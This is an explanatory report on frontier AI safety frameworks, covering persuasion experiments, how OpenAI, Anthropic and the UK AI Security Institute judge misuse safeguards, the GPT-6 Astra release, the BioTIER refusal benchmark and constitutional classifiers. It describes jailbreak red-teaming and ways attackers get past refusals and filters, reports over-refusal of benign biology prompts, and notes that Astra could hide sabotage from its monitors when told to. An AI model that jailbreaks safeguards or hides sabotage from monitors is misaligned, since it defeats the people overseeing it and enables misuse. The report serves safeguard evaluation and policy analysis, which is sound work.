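Mowshowitz's argument applies well to a model at the old critical level, but no published experiment has found such a model. It applies less well to the models people have tested, whose effects on opinion are modest and fade. These limited effects may justify leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories. They don't explain why OpenAI also dropped it from the research categories, which exist for risks that are not yet severe or are still hard to measure.

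### Where the companies stand in 2026

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's official documents because of European law. While the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code, which companies can choose to sign, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework must satisfy the code, so it includes all four.

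OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It has set no tiers for manipulation, so a model cannot get an intermediate rating, or any other rating, for that risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing models beforehand.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept it in version 3.1, published in April. A model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". A model that reaches it needs a safety case before public release,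 as in biology. The 2026 version also added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which covers models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation.

The two companies also cover different events. Google's threshold applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the person being manipulated is talking to it. OpenAI's category includes influence operations and election interference. The consultant's 5,000 letters would belong in OpenAI's category but would probably fall outside Google's threshold, because their readers never use the model.

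### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to move participants towards a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

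The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.76 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.51, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.05. When the researchers recontacted participants in the first study a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is more durable than OpenAI's own result after one week, although the two studies differed in topics, country and method.

Because Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and instructions at random, they could work out what made the difference.

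| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Open models with a second model choosing their most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
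| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The first row compares two versions of GPT-4o that are roughly the same size and differ mainly in their later training. The newer one was over a third more persuasive, so a rating from August 2024 would have been out of date within eight months.

Tailoring messages to each voter did very little, though many people fear it. Akbulut and colleagues note that an earlier study, by Matz and colleagues, found tailored messages significantly more persuasive. Factual claims did much more, and each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of added effect. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model told to make things up became less accurate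 but no more persuasive.

The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points with everything tuned for persuasion, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. That would be a very large effect for a nine-minute conversation. However, the participants were crowd-workers in a paid survey, and few people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long. The researchers consider this an important limit on how far the result applies outside a survey.

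Akbulut and colleagues studied what people do as well as what they believe, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The comparison group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

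The results varied a lot between topics. On investments, people who had talked to either version changed sides more often than those who had read the cards and were more willing to stake their own money. On public policy, both versions persuaded more people and collected more petition signatures, but did not significantly increase donations. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward its side. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The sizes of these effects can't be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, because reading one-sided cards is itself a form of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions only in the same session, so their study doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

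Researchers used another AI model to count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the model instructed to manipulate was usually no more successful. People who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Attempts to turn people against another group were associated with more belief change. Both findings are correlations and may have other causes.

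Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how persuasive the models released in 2026 are.

### Whether biology safeguards carry over

The main safeguards against biological misuse are refusals and filters, monitoring of users, and restricted access. Only monitoring transfers well to persuasion.

A filter for biology can often recognise dangerous material in a single exchange, because instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous whoever asks for them. But the resident's request for a letter about the clinic looks the same as any one of the consultant's 5,000. A filter strict enough to stop the consultant would also stop the resident, and charities, students and campaigners who want help making a case. A persuasion filter could still catch openly deceptive requests, such as one for 500 fake local voters or for a leaflet with the wrong polling date.

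A filter could look for manipulative tactics instead of political topics, but the experiments suggest that it would miss much of what persuades people. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were most persuasive when they gave many facts, and the appeals to fear and guilt that Akbulut and colleagues counted seem, if anything, to have put people off. Blocking those appeals would still be worthwhile because users have an interest in not being manipulated, but it would do little to stop a competent influence operation.

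Restricted access has a similar problem, because almost everyone has legitimate reasons to write persuasively. By contrast, few people outside vetted laboratories need a model's most dangerous biology abilities, so a developer can reserve those abilities for the laboratories. A developer could vet customers who want large volumes of political text, but a customer could avoid vetting by dividing the work among many small accounts.

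Filters and access rules also work only if an attacker needs the developer's model. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, and had a second model pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who can do this doesn't need to get past a large company's refusals, and the company can't monitor them. Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with biological weapons. It advises against more expensive security because it argues that the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. The Llama result is another reason not to spend more, because a thief would gain little that they couldn't build themselves.

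Monitoring suits persuasion better because a developer can look across many requests. One account that asks for thousands of letters in different voices stands out, even if each letter is harmless on its own. Late detection also does less damage. In biology, one successful conversation might be enough to cause a disaster, so closing the account a week later may be too late. A persuasion campaign that loses its accounts after 300 of 5,000 letters has lost most of its effect, unless the election is the next day. The case for OpenAI's preference for monitoring depends on how reliably a developer detects such patterns, and testing that is a separate problem.

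### What developers can show before release

A developer can measure how far a model shifts opinions in a conversation, compared with a person or with its previous model. As in biology, it should test a model without safeguards, here one trained and instructed to be as persuasive as possible, because a few lines of instruction alone added more than two points to the opinion shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. It can also count how often the model manipulates people when given a goal but not told to manipulate, and check that it refuses open requests for fake identities. Such tests are easier to repeat because Google DeepMind has published the materials for Akbulut and colleagues' method. The company already uses the method on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026).

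Researchers can't ethically swing a real election or talk people out of real medical treatment, so they test persuasion using states with safe seats, invented supplements and small bonuses. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played its participants recordings arguing the opposite side. These precautions are right, but they leave the most harmful cases untested.

The number of people a campaign will reach is even harder to establish in advance. Suppose it targets a million people, and 2% of them have a long conversation with its chatbot. If each of those people shifts by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average shift across the million is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. If half the million have the conversation, the average is 2 points. Experiments can estimate the size of the shift and how much of it lasts, but the share of people who take part depends on the campaign,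 the platform and what else is competing for their attention.

Short messages avoid some of this difficulty, because people see them without agreeing to a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' survey, 200-word messages had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, or about 7 points. People scrolling past a post will pay less attention than people in a paid survey, so the real effect is probably much smaller. Still, a threshold based only on conversations leaves out short messages, which are the easiest form to distribute.

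Only evidence from real use can show who is running campaigns, how many people see them, and whether opponents or journalists expose them. A developer's monitoring supplies part of this evidence. In the clinic example, the developer can see one customer asking for 5,000 letters but not where the letters end up. The social network can see thousands of new accounts with similar opinions, but it may not know that one person used a chatbot to write for all of them. The two companies would have to share what they know to see the whole operation, and even then they could not tell how many residents had changed their minds.

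## What counts as sufficient safeguards

A developer that has rated a model as dangerous must decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Until 2026, Anthropic required them to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Neither standard can be applied to a real case until someone specifies which harm the safeguards should prevent, who might try to cause it, how fully the safeguards should prevent it, and what evidence would show that they do.

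A company that says its chatbot is safe against biological misuse might mean that the chatbot refuses a teenager who asks for a pathogen recipe, which ordinary refusal training is usually enough to achieve. It might also mean that a trained microbiologist with a dozen accounts, a collection of jailbreaks and six months to try them would get nothing useful. Perhaps no safeguards in use today would fully stop the microbiologist.

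Developers also differ in how much they aim to prevent. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. In the public version of GPT-6 Astra, it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". That makes sense for the novices in its threat model for the High level, but would make less sense for an expert who lacks one crucial fact, since one answer might be enough.

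### Why OpenAI stopped retesting safeguarded models

Until 2025, OpenAI reran its capability evaluations with safeguards on, which could show only that ordinary requests failed. In the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called this method "totally inadequate" because users can get around safeguards with jailbreaks.

Suppose a model without safeguards answers 70 of 100 questions about virus production correctly. With safeguards, it refuses 95 of the 100 and gets 3 of the other 5 right, so its score falls from 70% to 3%. But the test asks each question only once, in plain words. An attacker can rephrase a question, split it into harmless-looking parts or copy a jailbreak from the internet. If one jailbreak works on every question, the model's score returns to about 70%.

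OpenAI's results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much worse a model can do when prompts are designed to defeat its safeguards. The model responded safely to 94.3% of a set of severe biological requests drawn from synthetic data, red teaming and real use. It refused only 10.3% of severe biological prompts that other AI models had written specifically to defeat GPT models. Both figures are for the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the public product. Astra scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests, so the very large difference between the models appears only on the jailbreak test.

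### OpenAI's three claims against misuse

The 2025 framework replaced the retest with a separate argument for each plausible way a user of the product could cause severe harm. OpenAI first lists these routes, then must establish at least one of three claims for each: robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access.

*Robustness* means users cannot get the model to use its dangerous ability. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, harden it against jailbreaks, or remove dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI suggests evidence such as red teaming that records how much effort each successful attack took, and public rewards for finding jailbreaks.

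When OpenAI makes a claim about *usage monitoring*, it assumes the model has already helped someone it shouldn't have. It then has to show that automated monitors and human reviewers will catch that person before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI can measure what share of harmful conversations the monitors find, how quickly staff respond, how long a new jailbreak keeps working, and how many accounts a tester can open without anyone noticing.

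For *trust-based access*, the developer claims that the customers who receive an ability will not use it for severe harm. The safeguards include identity checks and measures to stop banned users from coming back. OpenAI also suggests widening access in stages and watching for abuse at each one.

A developer needs only one claim per route, but that claim has to fit the harm. Slow monitoring, for example, may be adequate against an attack that takes months of repeated questions. Trusted access fails if a criminal takes over a trusted customer's account, a possibility OpenAI included in its threat model for Astra.

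Some of the suggested evidence is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI lists the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments as possible support for robustness. Stein-Perlman doubted that this number helps much in assessing the risk from a sophisticated team that repeatedly jailbreaks a new model, but he thought it might help with harms that become serious only when a hundred teams cause them.

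Developers usually combine several safeguards, but adding layers helps much less if they fail on the same requests. If refusals miss one harmful request in ten and a filter misses one in ten of those, one in a hundred gets through. But if the disguises that get past the refusals also get past the filter, one in ten still gets through. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of harmful biological requests separately from the classifiers.

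### The Safeguards Report and the final decision

OpenAI collects its case for release in an internal document called a Safeguards Report. According to the OpenAI framework, it should cover:

- the ways severe harm could happen in this deployment, with the safeguards for each
- how well those safeguards work
- the residual risk
- notable limitations of the information

For each safeguard, OpenAI also has to choose a way to measure it and an "efficacy threshold", the result that counts as good enough. It expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most reports may need little new testing.

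The Safety Advisory Group reads the report alongside the model's capability results and the threat model. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

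The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, normally for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

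Stein-Perlman expected these bodies to make little difference. He advised readers to assume that OpenAI does whatever its leadership wants, and doubted that the advisory group or the board would object successfully. The rules alone can't confirm this, because it depends on how people behave. But under the rules, only the board can overrule leadership, and it doesn't have to approve each release in advance.

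### Five steps for a biology assistant

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general, five-step procedure. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and it developed the principles after evaluating several models' safeguards. Its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. A hypothetical product shows how the steps work.

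Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant that helps students and laboratories with experiments. The company finds in testing that, without safeguards, the assistant could guide a biology graduate through growing a dangerous virus.

The company begins by stating its requirements. Its usage policy already forbids customers to make weapons, and the institute recommends turning such a ban into a requirement on the safeguards, with the attackers and assumptions spelled out. The company writes that its safeguards must prevent a biology graduate, working alone for six months with $10,000, from getting workable instructions for any virus on a fixed list. It assumes that this person can open several accounts and copy jailbreaks from the internet, but cannot steal the model. (The institute's principles do not cover protection against theft.)

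The company then plans its safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse and adds a classifier. The institute would call both of these system safeguards because they apply to people who already have access. The company also reserves advanced virology help for laboratories whose identity it has checked, which is an access safeguard. Finally, it pays people to report jailbreaks and retrains the classifier on what they find. This is a maintenance safeguard, meant to keep the others effective.

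The third step is to gather evidence. The company hires ten biology graduates who are good at jailbreaking and gives each 100 hours. It also runs a fixed set of harmful requests and uses another AI model to search for new attacks. An outside firm checks the results because the institute considers third parties important at this stage. Nine testers get nothing useful, but one obtains a nearly complete protocol after 80 hours.

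Before deciding, the company needs a plan to reassess its safeguards regularly, because attackers will keep developing new jailbreaks. It will repeat the assessment every three months, and sooner if someone reports a jailbreak that works across many questions.

The last step is to decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. Here they do not, because one tester in ten almost succeeded in far less than six months. The company could fix the weakness and test again, or show that its monitors would have closed the tester's account well before the 80th hour. The institute recommends letting outsiders criticise the written justification and possibly publishing a redacted version.

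The steps do not determine how strict the company must be. The company could have followed them and still required protection only against a person with one account and a weekend to spend on the attempt. But anyone who read that requirement could see how weak it was, whereas a statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk would have hidden how strict the company had chosen to be.

### Anthropic's standard before and after 2026

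When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed the relevant capability threshold once it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. The deployment standard required those safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

Anthropic's requirements depended on who would use the model. For products open to the public, the safeguards had to pass intensive red teaming. For models used internally, in safety testing or by sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic required both access controls and monitoring.

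In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection. Access controls would tailor safeguards to each group of users. Classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time. Slower monitors would then examine the answers in more detail, and a response team would deal with jailbreaks that got through. If the team couldn't fix a jailbreak immediately, it could temporarily change the model's instructions to reinforce the restrictions.

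Anthropic was especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. When it revised the policy in May 2025, it explained that its biological threat model involved large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. On that view, one harmful answer is a much smaller failure than a jailbreak that anyone can copy and reuse.

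The 2026 policy changed what Anthropic promises. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained using written rules about what to allow and what to block. The policy also recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that, with such protections in place, individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a developer's products or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee it.

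Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep risk at an acceptable level and had some freedom over how to do so. It now promises particular protections and expects, but does not promise, that they will keep risk acceptable. GovAI notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now commits to a delay only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, although it may pause in others.

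For novel weapons, the recommended standard is higher. Even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. At this level, Anthropic itself commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to sending policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, whether Anthropic thinks it meets the recommended standard, and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A report could therefore conclude that a model poses significant risk but that releasing it is still right. Under its earlier promise to keep risk acceptable, Anthropic would have had to call the risk acceptable before releasing the model.

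### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, 2026 policy, known weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Promised result | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None guaranteed, but the company expects to meet the "strong argument" standard |
| Promised safeguards | No fixed list, only examples | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Measurable threshold | One for each safeguard, which OpenAI chooses | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers |
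| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Receives the decision and the Risk Report, and must approve the report if comparisons with other companies' models play a major role |

Anthropic is more specific about what it will keep in place. A tester could in principle check its classifier commitment by attacking the old and new classifiers in the same way and comparing the results. This would show whether protection had declined since 2025, but not whether it was adequate in the first place.

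OpenAI's requirement could be stricter in practice, because OpenAI has to set a threshold for every safeguard. But its public account of Astra's safeguards reports many scores and does not appear to give the thresholds. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether a result passed comfortably, barely passed, or led OpenAI to lower the threshold.

At both companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business or report to those who do. Anthropic has a few more internal checks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decides jointly with the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receives the Risk Reports and must approve them whenever the board must. Anthropic must also share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object to a release but can't stop it.

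### How much is "sufficiently"?

OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk when it announced its 2025 framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new framework is more detailed than the old one about the kinds of safeguards and evidence that might count, but it doesn't state how much evidence is enough.

This was the main complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Stein-Perlman pointed out that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability. The phrase restates the question, since a sufficiently minimized risk is small enough by definition. He found the High threshold in biology just as unclear, because it could describe a model that enables one novice in 10,000 or one that enables every novice. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may be plenty in the first case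 and far too little in the second.

Anthropic's reasons for loosening its own policy are also reasons against a fixed pass mark for safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to prespecified capability evaluations because they might miss new risks or require more caution than the danger justified, and because its most accurate tests changed frequently. In 2026, it wrote that a fixed list of safeguards for future models would be "overly rigid". Similarly, it is hard to justify requiring a safeguard to stop 99% of attacks instead of 98%, and a developer could reach either figure by testing on easier attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol received safety scores of both 94.3% and 10.3% for severe biological risks, so a promise of "90% safe" would have meant almost nothing unless the developer named the test.

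That is a good argument against writing a permanent number into a policy, but a much weaker one against setting a target for one release before testing begins. The developer could specify the attackers' skills, time and access, and the kind of success that would block the release. The imagined biology company did this in two sentences. OpenAI already recommends measuring jailbreaks by the resources they require and sets thresholds internally, so publishing some of them would be a fairly small step. Details about how a filter works might help attackers, but they would learn very little from a statement such as "no universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours of expert work".

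Numbers of this kind would still have to be connected to the chance of actual harm, the subject of another UK publication, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Without published targets, readers can only judge a developer's argument after the fact. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the policy's "fundamental design principle". Flexibility lets developers respond to new evidence, but it also gives those in a hurry more room to decide that their existing safeguards are enough.

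### The release of GPT-6 Astra

When Astra received a Critical rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI had not yet written a standard for that level. Its 2025 framework gave example safeguards for High models. For a Critical model, the framework called on OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

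On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told the White House about the delay, and suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

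Other pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated its research systems more strongly from the internet and from each other. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

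OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. In a single announcement on September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating and found that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra used all three claims against misuse. For robustness, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it added classifiers as a backup to the refusals. It also expanded its monitoring of accounts it considered high-risk, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from those accounts. OpenAI gave access to the most dangerous cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

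These access limits greatly reduce what most customers can do. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue, according to the OpenAI system card. The public therefore received a model with Critical abilities but could use only a small part of them, as long as the safeguards held.

OpenAI disclosed some of the remaining weaknesses. Its searches had found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing attacks, and it had added protections against them. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from its monitors when testers told it to. The company also expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might slow or stop even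 tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. If "halt further development" meant stopping all work on Astra, OpenAI did not comply, because smaller-scale training and testing continued. On a more favourable reading, the rule applied to models that had reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until September 1, when it considered the new safeguards adequate. The framework also required OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it.

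The favourable reading is consistent with the text, but it makes the rule easy to satisfy. A company could continue limited work while a rating remained uncertain, then announce the rating and the solution on the same day. The decision would have been easier to check if OpenAI had written a general standard for Critical models before it had one to sell. Instead, OpenAI described the safeguards it had built for Astra and judged them sufficient. The system card summarises the Safeguards Report, but OpenAI has kept the full version internal, although it informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision.

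## Testing refusals and blocking filters

A public chatbot can withhold a dangerous answer in two ways. The model can refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate classifier can block the request or the answer. Users may hardly notice the difference, but testers need to know which one stopped a request, because an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by the other.

### Testing each layer alone

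Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful biology requests to a finished product. The classifier blocks 980 of them, and the model refuses 15 of the other 20, so the product stops 99.5%. But only 20 requests reached the model. It might have refused nearly all of the 980 or hardly any, which matters a lot if someone finds a way past the classifier. To find out, the testers have to switch the classifier off and send all 1,000 requests to the model.

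To test a classifier that screens a model's answers, testers need harmful answers, but a model with good refusals produces very few. Testers therefore connect the classifier to a model without safeguards.

Developers also have to test refusals and filters together, because people will use the combined product and because the connection between the parts can fail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a case from Anthropic's testing in which the classifier flagged harmful text but a programming error let some of it reach the user. This made it seem that one participant had completely defeated the safeguards.

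Testing refusals and filters separately also shows changes that a combined score would hide. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those tests covered many kinds of harm, and the public version kept its predecessor's biology safeguards, so a biology test of the finished product might have shown no change. Anthropic gives outside evaluators a version with refusal training, one without it, or both. SecureBio asks developers for the version customers will get and one with neither filters nor safety training.

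### BioTIER

SecureBio also runs a public test of how finished products respond to plain biology questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 prompts, which they sorted into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow set of highest-risk topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted safety testers |
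| Biomedical dual-use research of concern: useful research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless topics, and general questions about risky ones | 144 | Everyone |

Each model gets two scores. The hazardous score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it refuses, and the benign score is the share of the other 144 prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would have a hazardous score of 100% and a benign score of 0%. Ten of the 24 themes in the benign set are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so a low benign score doesn't necessarily mean a model refuses to help with biology homework.

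The researchers send each prompt ten times, with no follow-up messages. If the system doesn't block the request, three small AI models vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for. A partial answer to a hazardous prompt counts as a failure, even if it comes with warnings. The graders don't check whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives wrong instructions scores as badly as one that gives correct ones.

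In the spring and summer of 2026, Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results up to early November.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99% in October and November | 37.3% on October 29, 56.7% on November 5 |
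| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% in early October, about 80% in early November | 97–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | Roughly 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | Roughly 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

In the first round, the models with the highest refusal rates on hazardous prompts also had the highest rates on benign ones. Models with high average scores could still have large gaps. One theme, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best models failed to refuse. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

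The scores also changed after release. On July 2, a few weeks after the first run, Marshall and colleagues retested four models with the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points, GPT-5.5 lost 15 and Grok 4.20 lost 12. Gemini's refusals all came from the model itself in May, but by July nearly all were blocks by the surrounding system, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. The autumn changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also came from system-level blocks.

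A developer can strengthen or weaken a product's protection without releasing a new model, so the figures in a launch document may be wrong within weeks. Partly for this reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards over time. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

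BioTIER tests only direct requests in English, without jailbreaks or long conversations. It can therefore be a poor guide to what someone who tries harder will get, as OpenAI's two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### What a perfect score proves

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero, because a model that rarely fails will often get through a short test without failing.

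If the model fails with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A failure rate above 1% would produce at least one failure in 300 requests more than 95% of the time, so if a tester sees none, 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so a tester needs about 3,000 refusals in a row to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

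An attacker can try more than once. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is still nearly 10%. A product could therefore pass a test of 300 requests without a single failure and still be likely to fail against an attacker who makes 100 attempts in an afternoon.

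The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials are independent. Ten runs of the same question are not, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. If a model refused all 249 of BioTIER's highest-risk prompts in all ten runs, dividing 3 by 2,490 would give an upper bound of 0.12%. Treating each prompt as one trial gives 1.2%, which is more realistic but may still be too low, because failures cluster by topic.

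The bound also does not apply to requests unlike those in the test. It would hold for an attacker who picked requests at random from the same collection, but real attackers choose the requests most likely to work.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its constitutional classifiers, the filters its policy now uses as a minimum standard. To train them, the company writes a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safeguards then writes sample requests and answers for each category. Anthropic translates and rewords these samples, adds simulated attacks and harmless text, and trains a language model to tell forbidden content from the rest. To change what the filter blocks,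 the company can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

In the original design, one classifier reads the request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their best-known figures are split between them. The first was a prototype tested by human *red teaming*, authorised attempts to defeat safeguards in order to measure them. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted one that answered all ten, even though the graders accepted answers with half the detail an unsafeguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made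 it unusable as a product.

The second version was practical, but it covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks instead of people. Attacks kept out of the training data succeeded 86% of the time with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. When Anthropic applied the same improvements to the broader set of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

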